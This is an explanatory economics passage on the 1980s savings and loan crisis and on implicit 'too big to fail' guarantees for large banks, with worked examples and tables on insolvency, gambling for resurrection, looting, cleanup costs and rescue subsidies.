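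In October 1979 the Federal Reserve committed to bringing down inflation, and this time interest rates rose much further. Three-month Treasury bills paid 16.3 percent in May 1981, and the rate on a new thirty-year mortgage peaked at more than 18 percent.

Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $95 and holds $100 of mortgages, which earn 8 percent and have ten yearly payments of $14.90 left. If new mortgages also earn 8 percent, a buyer would pay $100 for the old ones. If new mortgages earn 14 percent, a buyer would discount each payment at 14 percent and pay only $78, which is less than the $95 the thrift still owes.

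| Market interest rate | Value of the mortgages | Capital at market value | Interest earned minus interest paid, next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 92 | −3 | 0.4 |
| 14% | 78 | −17 | −3.4 |

The last column assumes that the thrift pays depositors 2 percentage points less than the market rate. A 2-point rise in the market rate is enough to make the thrift insolvent.

Accounting rules let thrifts record mortgages at their original value, so their books did not show the fall in the mortgages' market value. Capital on the books shrank only as thrifts paid out more than they earned. The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Its tangible capital, which excludes goodwill and other intangible assets, fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982.

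The industry's position was much worse at market value. The economist Edward Kane estimated that about two-thirds of thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1982, and that the industry as a whole owed perhaps $109 billion more than it owned. That gap was 16 percent of its assets, close to the last row of the table. Estimates for earlier dates vary widely. An article from the Cato Institute puts the gap at $110 billion in 1980, before any deregulation, while Andrew Carron put it at $17.5 billion at the end of that year and $44.1 billion in mid-1981. Benston and colleagues think the published figures may be too high because they value mortgages at the interest rates of the time, which thrift managers and regulators expected to fall.

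### Relief instead of closure

At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets were insolvent even on their own books. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the FSLIC had only $6.3 billion.

Congress could have supplied the rest, but the Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public by closing hundreds of thrifts. Many officials also thought that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. This hope was reasonable, and rates did fall. But *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (DeGennaro and Thomson, 1992) points out that a thrift gains less from a fall in rates than it loses from a rise, because homeowners refinance high-rate mortgages when rates fall.

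The Federal Home Loan Bank Board chartered and supervised federal thrifts and ran the FSLIC. The Bank Board and Congress changed the rules so that weak thrifts could stay open and try to earn enough to recover. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 raised the insurance limit and began to phase out the federal ceilings on deposit interest. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 let thrifts make many more kinds of loans and let the Bank Board set their capital requirements as it saw fit.

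| Rule for federal thrifts | Before 1980 | By the end of 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance limit | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Interest on deposits | Federal ceilings | Ceilings on the way out |
| Minimum capital | 5% of insured deposits | 3% |
| Permitted loans | Mainly home mortgages | Also commercial property (up to 40% of assets), consumer loans (30%) and business loans (10%) |
| Largest loan on a property | A limited share of its value | 100% of its appraised value |
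| Ownership of a thrift with shares | At least 400 shareholders, none with more than 10% | One owner is enough |
| Time to write off goodwill | 10 years | Up to 40 years |

The case for some of this was reasonable. Savers were leaving for money market funds because thrifts could not pay them market rates, and a thrift that held only fixed-rate mortgages would be in the same trouble the next time rates rose. Reformers had recommended freer deposit rates and wider lending powers since the early 1970s. They also recommended stronger supervision and changes to deposit insurance, but Congress left both out.

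The capital rule let new and fast-growing thrifts hold much less than 3 percent. A new thrift had 20 years to reach the full requirement, so at first it needed only a twentieth of that, or 0.15 percent. Founders who put in $2 million could have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of their first year. The rule also applied to a thrift's average deposits over five years, which rewarded rapid growth. If deposits rose from $100 million to $500 million in equal yearly steps, the average was $300 million and the thrift needed $9 million of capital instead of $15 million.

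Accounting rules could even make taking over an insolvent thrift profitable. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) gives the example of a thrift with $3.8 billion of deposits and mortgages with a face value of $4 billion. High interest rates have cut the market value of the mortgages to $3 billion. Another thrift takes it over for nothing, acquiring $800 million more in debts than in assets. The buyer records the difference as an asset called goodwill, and the statistics show one fewer insolvent thrift.

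At an interest rate of 10 percent, the extra debt costs the buyer $80 million a year. But homeowners will repay the old mortgages at face value over about seven years, so the buyer can report an extra $143 million of income a year during that time. It has to write off only $20 million of goodwill a year, because the rules let it spread the write-off over 40 years. The buyer therefore reports an extra $43 million of profit a year, which it can pay out to its owners. Between June 1982 and December 1983, thrifts' goodwill rose from $7.9 billion to $22 billion, which was 67 percent of the industry's capital as regulators measured it.

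The states competed for charters, as they had around 1900. Many of California's largest thrifts switched to federal charters after the 1980 act, and the assets of its state-chartered thrifts fell from $82 billion to less than $30 billion in two years. From January 1983 California let its thrifts invest as much as they liked in property. The state had cut its supervisory staff from 178 in 1978 to 44 by 1983. Texas and Florida also had very loose rules. Since the FSLIC insured most state-chartered thrifts too, a state could attract them with generous powers and leave the federal insurer to pay for the losses.

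Federal supervision was not much better. In 1984 the average Bank Board examiner earned $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC. Examiners mostly checked whether thrifts were following the rules, and until 1987 they could not make a thrift set money aside promptly for doubtful loans. The officials who could act on the examiners' findings worked for regional Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts themselves owned. In September 1983 the regional office for much of the Southwest moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and examinations in the region fell by a third and stayed low for the next two years.

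### Nothing left to lose

The owners of an insolvent thrift have less to lose by gambling than the owners of a sound bank. Their capital is already gone, and they will also lose the charter and its future profits unless something rescues them.

Suppose a thrift has 90 of assets and 100 of insured deposits. If the insurer closes it today, the insurer pays 10 and the owners get nothing. If the thrift stays open, the owners can put everything into a property project that pays 120 with probability 0.2 and 70 otherwise.

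| | Closed now | Bet succeeds | Bet fails | Bet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 90 | 120 | 70 | 80 |
| Depositors receive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Insurer pays | 10 | 0 | 30 | 24 |

This project turns assets worth 90 into assets worth 80 on average, but the owners will choose it because they expect 4 from it instead of nothing. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The insurer's expected loss rises from 10 to 24. Of the extra 14, the owners get 4 and the project wastes 10.

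The gamble gets bigger if the thrift can grow. Suppose it first takes in another 100 of insured deposits and puts all 190 into projects of the same kind. The owners now expect to receive about 11, and the insurer expects to lose about 42. The thrift can get those deposits through brokers by offering slightly more interest than its neighbours.

### Growth, entry and exit

Thrifts' assets grew by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as those of commercial banks. Mortgage loans fell from 78 percent of thrift assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. Thrifts invested in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks risky loans to property developers were the main cause of failures after 1982.

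Loans to developers also let a thrift report profits before the developers had paid it anything. Suppose a developer needs $1 million for two years, and the thrift charges a 4 percent fee and 12 percent interest a year, or $280,000 in total. The thrift lends $1.28 million and pays itself the $280,000 out of the loan. It books the fee as income at once and the interest as it falls due, and the developer cannot miss a payment for two years, even if nobody wants the building. A thrift that made enough of these loans could hide the losses on its old ones.

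Thrift ownership was also changing. Depositors formally owned most thrifts, which were mutual associations without shareholders. But thrifts with shareholders grew from 21 percent of the industry in 1981 to 38 percent in 1986, when they held 64 percent of its assets. Many were converted mutuals, and others were new. The Bank Board had once granted charters based on whether a community needed another thrift, but under the Reagan administration it approved any application with competent managers and a sound business plan. The new owners included dentists with no banking experience and property developers, who could now own a source of loans.

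| Year | New thrifts | Failures | Mergers arranged by regulators | Voluntary mergers | Insolvent but open at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 68 | 11 | 21 | 63 | 43 |
| 1981 | 25 | 34 | 54 | 215 | 112 |
| 1982 | 26 | 73 | 184 | 215 | 415 |
| 1983 | 47 | 51 | 34 | 83 | 515 |
| 1984 | 133 | 26 | 14 | 31 | 695 |
| 1985 | 88 | 54 | 10 | 47 | 705 |
| 1986 | 27 | 65 | 5 | 45 | 672 |

In 1984, 22 percent of thrifts were insolvent but still open. Only 0.8 percent failed that year, and five new thrifts got charters for every one that failed, so a researcher who looked only at failures and new charters would conclude that the crisis ended in 1983.

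Texas thrifts grew by 117 percent in the three years to 1985. Empire Savings of Mesquite, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, and failed in March 1984. By then, large certificates of deposit made up over 90 percent of its debts. At the end of 1987, Texas thrifts held 44 percent of the assets of all thrifts that were insolvent under the regulators' lenient accounting, and the state's unprofitable thrifts accounted for 62 percent of losses nationwide.

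Insolvent thrifts also hurt sound institutions. They bid so hard for deposits that even well-capitalized Texas banks had to pay about half a percentage point more than banks elsewhere. Banks also loosened their lending terms to keep developers as customers. The bankers near the 6,000 line had reacted to competition in much the same way, but their rivals had no insured deposits to lend.

After Empire failed, the Bank Board restricted thrifts' growth, and the industry's growth rate fell from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to less than 10 percent in 1985. The industry, the administration and several influential members of Congress fought the Board's attempts to go further. By then thrifts had already made many of the worst loans.

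### Bets and theft

Akerlof and Romer argued that many of these thrifts behaved in ways that gambling could not explain. A lender who gambles on a loan still hopes it will pay off, and so checks the borrower's income and keeps the paperwork. Some thrifts did not ask borrowers to fill in an application.

Their alternative explanation is that owners were looting. Owners run a thrift well if doing so is worth more to them than the most they can take out of it now, after allowing for the risk of prosecution. If they can get more by looting, they take the money and leave the debts to the insurer.

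Suppose a thrift is really worth 3, but inflated profits on construction loans let its owners pay themselves 5. They do better by taking the 5 and letting the thrift fail. Once they plan to do this, they no longer care what its assets will be worth, so they will make a loan that eventually loses 30 if it lets them take out another 1 this year. The insurer's loss can therefore be many times the owners' gain. This looting differs from gambling, in which the owners still hope the thrift will survive.

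Large dividends attracted attention, so owners found other ways to take money out. They could sell their own land to the thrift at an inflated price, or have it lend to partners who passed some of the money back. At Empire, a group of developers and thrift owners sold similar pieces of land to one another at higher and higher prices, which gave a friendly appraiser recent sales to cite when valuing the land for a loan. Federal rules limited how much a thrift could lend to one borrower, so Empire paid finder's fees to people who brought in new "developers", who needed only a presentable financial statement.

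Akerlof and Romer added up the cost of about 100 thrifts where government investigators thought the evidence of fraud was strongest, and got $54 billion, about a third of the final cost of the crisis. That total includes everything those thrifts lost, whether through theft, bad luck or the rise in interest rates of 1979–82, so it isn't an estimate of how much owners stole. It also leaves out any looting that investigators never noticed.

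Benjamin Esty found that 26.8 percent of thrifts with shareholders failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 percent of mutual thrifts. The managers of a mutual could lose their jobs if it failed and had no easy way to collect the profits if a gamble succeeded. The difference in failure rates fits looting and gambling equally well.

The Dallas property market is harder to explain as a series of honest bets. In 1983 a fifth of the office space in both Houston and Dallas–Fort Worth was empty. Houston builders cut new office construction from 29 million square feet that year to 3.5 million in 1985. Dallas–Fort Worth builders put up about 20 million square feet in 1985, when 23 percent of the space there was empty. Dallas depended less on oil, which may be why its boom peaked later. But local developers said they were puzzled that lenders kept financing new towers next to empty ones, and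 one blamed the thrifts as early as October 1983.

Two economists who commented on the paper were only partly convinced. Robert Hall observed that it gave plenty of evidence of inflated profits but very little that money reached the owners. Incompetence could explain many of the same loans. Gregory Mankiw pointed out that looting and gambling complement each other, since an owner who makes a long-shot bet has good reason to take money out in case it fails. He also asked how people would have judged the Texas thrifts if the price of oil had doubled in 1986 instead of halving.

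The evidence of theft at Empire is strong, because the group had made up the land prices among themselves. The extent of looting across the industry is uncertain. An insurer can decide when to close a thrift without knowing that extent, since closing it promptly would stop both the gambling and the looting.

### Whether weaker thrifts took more risk

The theory predicts that thrifts with less to lose will take more risk, and several kinds of evidence support it. The best evidence comes from Gan's study of the Texas property crash, which found that city thrifts with poorer profit prospects were more likely to increase their property investments or to fail.

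Elijah Brewer and Thomas Mondschean studied the interest rates thrifts paid on deposits from 1987 to 1991. Thrifts with less capital and riskier assets paid higher rates, even on fully insured deposits. Since insured savers have little reason to ask for extra interest, the higher rates suggest weak thrifts were especially eager for money. Part of the difference may reflect doubts about whether the FSLIC could pay promptly.

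Federal Reserve economists in Dallas found that Texas thrifts that later failed had charged 0.76 percentage points more on mortgages than those that stayed solvent. For the 35 thrifts that had grown by more than 50 percent a year between 1980 and 1984 and later became insolvent, the gap was 1.48 points. Borrowers who accept high rates have often been turned down by other lenders. But the comparison groups thrifts by whether they later failed, and some of the failed thrifts would have survived if Texas property prices had kept rising.

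Many weak thrifts did not gamble, or not enough to ruin themselves. The General Accounting Office followed 222 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules at the end of 1982. By September 1986, 65 of them were solvent again, although only 25 of those had capital above 3 percent of assets. Another 80 were still insolvent, and 77 had merged, closed or needed help from the FSLIC. The wait helped some thrifts, but Woodward (1993), an economist on the Republican staff of the House Budget Committee, reported that most troubled thrifts had closed by the end of 1992 or were about to close.

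### Insurers that ran out of money

Not every thrift had federal insurance. In the early 1980s, state-sponsored schemes in Ohio, Maryland, Massachusetts, North Carolina and Pennsylvania insured about 590 thrifts with combined assets of $12.2 billion. These schemes collapsed or closed during the decade.

Like the Kansas bank guarantee of the 1920s, each scheme depended on the institutions of one state. But national coverage doesn't protect a scheme against rising interest rates, which hurt thrifts across the country at the same time. The FSLIC, which covered the whole country, was also insolvent by the end of 1986, with reserves of −$6.3 billion.

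But the FSLIC could keep operating, because most savers assumed that Congress would pay if the FSLIC could not. It was still insuring deposits at the end of 1988, when its reserves stood at −$75 billion. A state scheme without such backing could not have let its losses grow for so long. Federal backing spared savers the losses that Kansas depositors had suffered, but it also let Congress put off paying.

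### The clean-up

In 1987 Congress let the FSLIC borrow up to $10.8 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any year. The thrift industry had lobbied hard against giving the FSLIC new money. In 1988 the FSLIC dealt with 222 thrifts, mostly by offering buyers promissory notes, guarantees and tax breaks, which used little cash but cost more in the end.

The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of August 1989 abolished the FSLIC and the Bank Board. It gave a temporary agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, $50 billion to close insolvent thrifts and sell their assets. The act also tightened capital rules and phased out the special treatment of goodwill. Thrifts that had taken over insolvent ones in exchange for that treatment sued, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had broken its contracts.

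Fifty billion dollars was not nearly enough to cover the new agency's losses. By June 1991 official projections had reached $100–160 billion, partly because examiners were finding far larger losses than the thrifts had reported. The final figure was lower because property prices later recovered and interest rates fell. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* covers the thrifts that failed from 1986 to 1995.

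| | Thrifts | Assets | Cost to taxpayers | Cost to the industry | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSLIC, 1986–89 | 296 | $125 billion | $41.0 billion | $22.0 billion | $63.0 billion |
| Resolution Trust Corporation, 1989–95 | 747 | $394 billion | $75.6 billion | $7.1 billion | $82.7 billion |
| Tax breaks and extra borrowing costs | | | $7.3 billion | | $7.3 billion |
| Total | 1,043 | $519 billion | $123.8 billion | $29.1 billion | $152.9 billion |

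The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Taxpayers bore 81 percent of the cost. Other estimates ran as high as $500 billion, and the largest ones usually included decades of interest on the money that the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut leave this interest out, just as the price of a $100,000 house is still $100,000 even though a buyer with a 30-year loan may pay the lender more than $300,000 in total.

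The total comes to 29 percent of the failed thrifts' assets, about the same as the average loss on failed banks in the late 1980s. The bill was so large mainly because the failed thrifts held so many assets. The national commission's estimate of $25 billion for early 1983 assumed a shortfall of 10 percent at thrifts with $220 billion of assets. The final shortfall was nearly three times as high in percentage terms, at thrifts with more than twice as many assets.

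### How much of the loss came from waiting

The $25 billion has to be adjusted before it can be compared with the final bill, because $1 in 1983 was worth much more than $1 ten years later. Akerlof and Romer adjusted it using the interest rate on Treasury bills, which turns $25 billion in early 1983 into about $50 billion in 1993. The actual cost in 1993 money was about $140 billion, so delay would account for more than 60 percent of the loss.

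Other researchers chose different starting points and got broadly similar answers:

- Akerlof and Romer asked what the crisis would have cost if every thrift had lost as much per dollar of assets as the mutual thrifts did after 1982. The answer was just under $60 billion in 1993 money, which leaves nearly 60 percent of the actual cost to explain.
- DeGennaro and Thomson took the 996 thrifts that failed to meet capital standards at the end of 1979. They found that the later cost of closing those that failed or were likely to fail was more than twice what prompt action would have cost, after discounting.
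- The Congressional Budget Office studied 1,130 thrifts that regulators closed or expected to close between 1980 and 1991. It estimated that closing each one as soon as its tangible capital ran out could have saved up to $66 billion in 1990 money.

Each of these estimates has a weakness. The Budget Office left out thrifts that became insolvent and then recovered, which makes prompt closure look cheaper than it would have been. DeGennaro and Thomson's estimate starts before most of the rise in interest rates, when nobody knew how large the losses would be. The commission's $25 billion estimate covered only thrifts that were insolvent on their books.

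Market values give a very different result. If the industry was $109 billion short at the end of 1982, that shortfall would have grown to more than $200 billion by 1993 at the Treasury bill rate. The final bill was smaller, but this is not evidence that waiting saved money, because falling interest rates filled much of the gap. The government could have had that gain for itself by taking over the insolvent thrifts, holding their mortgages until rates fell and then selling them. Because it left the owners in place, they kept the gains at the thrifts that recovered, and the insurer paid for the rest.

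Mutual savings banks show what the rate rise might have cost under stricter supervision. They held much the same mortgages as thrifts and had suffered the same losses on them, but most had FDIC insurance. The FDIC closed some and let others stay open with very little capital, but restricted what they could do. It spent about $7 billion on them from 1981 to 1986. They had a quarter of the thrifts' assets, so treating thrifts the same way would have cost about $28 billion. That figure is somewhat too low because some savings banks got into trouble later. Still, it suggests that letting weak institutions stay open need not be ruinous if the regulator stops them from growing and taking new risks.

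At the end of 1985, 705 thrifts with $358 billion of assets, a third of the industry's total, were already insolvent, measured by tangible capital. GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1986) reported to Congress in September 1986 that the number of insolvent thrifts had grown steadily since 1982. Falling property prices and the tax law of 1986 clearly added to the losses. The law withdrew generous write-offs for commercial property that Congress had granted in 1981, which made many buildings worth less than their loans. The price of oil halved in the same year.

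Texas banks went through the same property crash under tighter supervision. In 1987, 13 percent of their property loans were behind on repayment, their worst figure since the Depression, compared with 29 percent at Texas thrifts. The thrifts had also helped cause the crash by financing many of the empty buildings.

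## Rescues of large banks and the laws meant to limit them

Thrift depositors had a legal promise of repayment, even after their insurer ran out of money. Lenders to a very large bank may expect the government to repay them without any such promise, an expectation called an implicit guarantee. The guarantee has no limit, the bank pays no premium for it, and it is only as strong as creditors' belief that officials will step in. Officials gave creditors good reason for that belief in 1984, when they rescued a bank in Chicago.

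### Who was saved at Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the country. Between 1976 and 1981 its assets grew from $21 billion to $45 billion and its domestic business loans nearly tripled, according to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*. A competitor complained that Continental was lending at a fixed 16 percent when the prime rate, which banks charge their best customers, was 20 percent. Illinois still had unit banking, so the bank had one building and few ordinary savers. It raised most of its money in large, short-term sums from companies, other banks and foreign investors. By 1984 insured deposits made up about 15 percent of its debts, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*.

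These large creditors had good reason to watch Continental, but they were slow to react. Stock analysts praised its managers, and in March 1982 a major rating agency still gave it the top grade. That July a small Oklahoma bank called Penn Square failed, and it emerged that Continental had bought $1 billion of oil and gas loans from it. Continental's lenders then demanded higher interest. In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy set off a run, mostly by electronic transfer, and Continental lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days.

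The Federal Reserve lent Continental Illinois $3.6 billion in 1984 and 16 banks put together another $4.5 billion, but the run went on. On May 17 the FDIC promised to protect all the bank's depositors and general creditors, whatever the amount. Withdrawals still resumed that summer, and nobody wanted to buy the bank. In July the FDIC took on $4.5 billion of the bank's bad loans, put in $1 billion of capital and received 80 percent of the parent company.

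| Group | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| Depositors under the $100,000 limit | Fully protected, as the law promised |
| Depositors above the limit | Fully protected |
| The bank's other general creditors | Fully protected |
| Bondholders of the parent company | Protected, because their contracts forced the FDIC to put its capital in through the parent |
| Shareholders | Lost nearly everything |
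| Top managers and directors | Lost their positions |

The FDIC eventually put its loss on Continental at about $1.1 billion, or 3 percent of the bank's assets, far below the usual loss of about 30 percent. But that figure leaves out the risk the government took, for which a private investor buying into Continental in July 1984 would have wanted a high return.

Officials mainly feared the effect on other banks, almost 2,300 of which had money at Continental. The FDIC counted 66 banks with more than their entire capital there and another 113 with at least half. Staff of the House banking committee objected that this count ignored the insurance on the first $100,000 and whatever a receiver could recover. The FDIC's chairman replied that small banks would still have lost more than $1 billion and had the rest of their money frozen for a long time. Later studies of share prices found only weak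 evidence that investors had expected the trouble to spread.

The rescue also ended an FDIC experiment. In 13 bank failures in 1983 and 1984, the agency had repaid insured depositors in full but everyone else only in part, based on how much it expected the banks' assets to sell for. It had hoped to extend this approach to banks of every size so that large depositors would start paying attention to the risks their banks took.

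### What the Comptroller said, and what investors heard

In September 1984 Comptroller C. T. Conover told a congressional hearing that regulators had no way to close one of the 11 largest banks and pay off only its insured depositors. According to R Street, a think tank, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government would not let any of the 11 fail. Congressman Stewart McKinney told the hearing: "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail."

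O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, compared how bank share prices moved around the announcement with how they usually moved. Shares of the banks that investors thought were covered rose and shares of the others fell, even though Continental's shareholders had just been nearly wiped out. The likely reason is that a bank whose creditors feel safe can borrow more cheaply, and its owners keep the savings as long as the bank survives.

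O'Hara and Shaw also found that investors had reacted to the policy as the Journal described it, not as Conover had intended it. So a newspaper report helped determine which banks investors believed had the guarantee. This was a single announcement, however, and we can't tell from share prices how long that belief lasted.

### How an expected rescue changes interest rates

Suppose someone lends a bank $1 for a year. The bank defaults with probability p, and the lender then gets nothing unless the government steps in, which it does with probability g. The lender loses only if the bank defaults and no rescue comes, and the chance of that is p(1 − g). If safe investments pay no interest, the lender breaks even at the interest rate i that solves

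(1 − p(1 − g))(1 + i) = 1

| Chance of a rescue (g) | Interest rate if default risk is 10% | Interest rate if default risk is 20% | Cost of doubling the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 25.0% | 13.9 points |
| 50% | 5.3% | 11.1% | 5.8 points |
| 80% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.1 points |
| 95% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 points |

If lenders expect no rescue, doubling a bank's risk raises the interest rate it pays from 11 percent to 25 percent. If they think a rescue is 80 percent likely, the rate rises only from 2 percent to 4 percent. On $100 million of debt, the expected rescue saves the bank about $9 million a year at the lower risk and about $21 million at the higher one. The subsidy grows with risk, just as the value of deposit insurance did in Merton's formula.

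The bottom two rows matter for the estimates below. When the chance of a rescue falls from 95 to 80 percent, the interest rate quadruples because the chance of no rescue rises from 5 to 20 percent, even though most people would still call a rescue very likely.

Creditors also have to guess which of them a rescue would protect. *Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector* (2025) found that senior lenders did not charge Canada's six largest banks for risk, but it found some sign that holders of subordinated debt did, who are paid only after other creditors.

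### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which weren't banks, had the biggest implicit government guarantee in American history. They buy mortgages from lenders, turn most of them into securities whose payments they guarantee, and borrow money to hold the rest. Congress created both companies, but private shareholders came to own them.

The law required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to state on their bonds that the federal government did not guarantee the debt. Investors still lent to the companies at rates close to the Treasury's, because each had a credit line at the Treasury and special tax treatment, and much of the country's housing finance depended on them. Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2005 that the implicit subsidy accounted for much of the companies' market value. In related work, Passmore and two colleagues found that the companies'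 cheap funding lowered mortgage rates by only about 0.07 percentage points.

The companies could also operate with very little capital. The law required 45 cents of capital for every $100 of mortgages they guaranteed but did not hold, so a loss of half a percent would use up that capital. Ordinary lenders would have charged a lot for that risk.

In September 2008, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which together owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages. The Treasury put in about $190 billion over the following years. Bondholders got everything they were owed, while the shares lost nearly all their value. Investors had correctly expected a rescue despite the disclaimer printed on the bonds. The companies later paid the Treasury more in dividends than it had put in, but, as at Continental, a good outcome doesn't mean the guarantee was free when the government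 gave it.

### The act of 1991

By 1991 the thrifts had cost taxpayers a great deal of money and the FDIC's fund was nearly exhausted. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act was meant to make banks pay for risk, regulators act sooner and large depositors bear losses.

The FDIC began to charge premiums based on risk in 1993, at between 23 and 31 cents a year per $100 of deposits. The 8-cent difference between the safest and riskiest banks was far too small to discourage a serious gamble. In the earlier example of a bank with deposits of 95, moving to riskier assets raised the value of the guarantee by 3.6, or about $3.80 per $100 of deposits. Under a 1996 law, well-rated banks stopped paying once the fund had reached its target, and for about ten years, including most of the property boom, more than nine banks in ten paid nothing. By the end of 2009 the fund was about $21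 billion in deficit, and the FDIC had to collect three years of premiums in advance.

To make regulators act sooner, the law tied their duties to a bank's capital ratio. A bank that falls below the required level has to submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and regulators must limit its growth and its dividends. If its capital falls to 2 percent of assets, they normally have 90 days to close the bank. Congress wanted to prevent the forbearance that had let insolvent thrifts stay open.

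The law also required the FDIC to handle each failure in the way that cost the insurance fund least. The FDIC could no longer protect uninsured depositors if that added to the fund's loss. By its count, uninsured depositors went unprotected in 19 percent of the failures and rescues of 1986–91 and in 62 percent of those of 1992–94. Measured by the assets of the banks involved, the share rose from 12 to 65 percent. But no very large bank failed in the second period, so the law had not yet been tested in a case like Continental.

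Congress lets the FDIC ignore the least-cost rule if following it would endanger the financial system, a provision often called the systemic risk exception. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend this, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. Banks then pay for the extra loss through a special charge.

### Whether acting early worked

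If a regulator closes a bank while its capital is still 2 percent of its assets, and its books are accurate, the insurer should lose nothing. Yet the FDIC's average loss in 2008–12 was 28 percent, hardly lower than in the late 1980s, before the law existed. If a bank's books show assets of 100 and debts of 98, and the insurer loses 28, the assets bring in only 70. The 2 percent line makes little difference when the books overstate the assets by 30.

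The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the policy in 2011. Every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed had cost the fund money. These losses were about as large, relative to assets, as those at failed banks that had not gone through the process.

One problem is that capital signals trouble late. A bank records a loss only when it admits that a loan has gone bad, while its rapid growth and expensive funding may have been visible for years. Rebel Cole and Lawrence White later estimated that closing the failed banks of those years sooner, once their capital was too small to cover likely losses on bad loans, would have saved more than a third of the cost. Closure itself causes some of the loss, which earlier action would not remove.

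The policy may still have done some good that these figures don't capture. Far fewer insolvent banks built up this time than the 705 insolvent thrifts of 1985, and weak banks did not keep growing for years. Premiums from other banks eventually covered the fund's losses. A comparison of losses per failed bank also leaves out any bank that raised capital under pressure from the law and survived.

### The rescues of 2008 and the powers of 2010

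Officials first used the exception in the autumn of 2008, for a planned sale of Wachovia that became unnecessary when another buyer came forward. Soon afterwards they used it to guarantee new bank debt and the accounts businesses use for payments. In October the Treasury also began putting capital directly into the largest banks.

The government treated creditors erratically that September. Bondholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost nothing. A week later the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and its lenders lost heavily, and the day after that the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG. When Washington Mutual failed later in the month, a buyer took over all its deposits at no cost to the insurance fund, but the bank's bondholders took losses. A lender estimating g would have had to revise the estimate several times in three weeks.

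The difficulty was partly legal, because the FDIC could take over a bank but not Lehman, AIG or a bank's parent company. Officials therefore had to choose between ordinary bankruptcy and public money. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the FDIC power to wind up such companies. It also required large banks to write plans for their own closure. The Atlanta Fed notes that if a plan isn't credible, regulators can eventually make the bank sell parts of its business. The Federal Reserve can no longer make an emergency loan designed for one failing company.

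The FDIC prefers to take over only the parent company and keep its bank open. Suppose a banking group has $100 in assets. Its bank owes $80 to depositors and other lenders, and the parent owes $12 to bondholders, leaving $8 for shareholders.

| | At the start | Assets fall by 15 | Assets fall by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 85 | 75 |
| Owed by the bank | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Left for the parent's bondholders | 12 | 5 | 0 |
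| Left for the shareholders | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0 | 5 |

After a loss of 15, the bondholders exchange their claim of 12 for ownership of a group with 5 of capital, so they lose 7. The bank's customers may notice nothing. A loss of 25 is more than the bonds can absorb. The FDIC can then borrow from the Treasury to keep the group running, and if the group's assets don't cover the loan, other large financial companies have to repay the rest.

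Some investors doubted that officials would go through with this. In interviews for GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), several large investors called the process credible, while others worried about what would happen if several big companies failed together. By then, two of the three main rating agencies had reduced or removed the government support they assumed in rating some large banks.

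### Estimates of the subsidy

Researchers can't observe the chance of a rescue, so they infer it from prices. *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail* (Brewer and Jagtiani, 2011) examines mergers between 1991 and 2004. It finds that banks paid at least $15 billion more than usual for deals that took them past the sizes commonly thought to guarantee a rescue. Banks might also have paid extra for other advantages of size, though it is less obvious why those would begin at the same thresholds.

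GAO compared the interest that large and small banks paid on their bonds. It ran 42 versions of its model for each year from 2006 to 2013, using different measures of size, risk and how easily the bonds traded. In all 42 versions for 2008 and 2009, the estimated borrowing cost was lower for a bank with $1 trillion of assets than for a bank with $10 billion and the same credit risk. In more than half of the versions for 2011–13, it was higher for the larger bank.

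Investors may still have expected rescues. If default risk is 0.5 percent, an 80 percent chance of a rescue lowers the interest rate in the formula by only 0.4 points, compared with 9 points when default risk is 10 percent. An implicit guarantee is therefore hard to detect in a calm year. GAO's results suggested that large banks might have had an advantage in 2010–13 too if credit risk had been as high as in the crisis.

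A newer method separates the risk of default from the chance of a rescue. Shareholders usually lose their money whether or not the government saves the creditors, so share and option prices show how likely investors think insolvency is. Suppose these prices imply a 2 percent chance of default in a year, and lenders would lose half their money without a rescue. Lenders who expected no help would charge 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percentage point, for that risk. If they charge only 0.05 points, they must think the chance of a rescue is 95 percent, while a charge of 0.2 points implies 80 percent.

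In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Berndt, Duffie and Zhu applied a much fuller model of this kind to six of the largest US banks. Before the financial crisis, investors saw about a 5 percent chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses. Afterwards the figure rose to about 10 percent, and at times to 20 percent, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Still too big to fail?* (2025). For a given risk of insolvency, the banks' cost of borrowing from large investors rose by roughly 170 percent.

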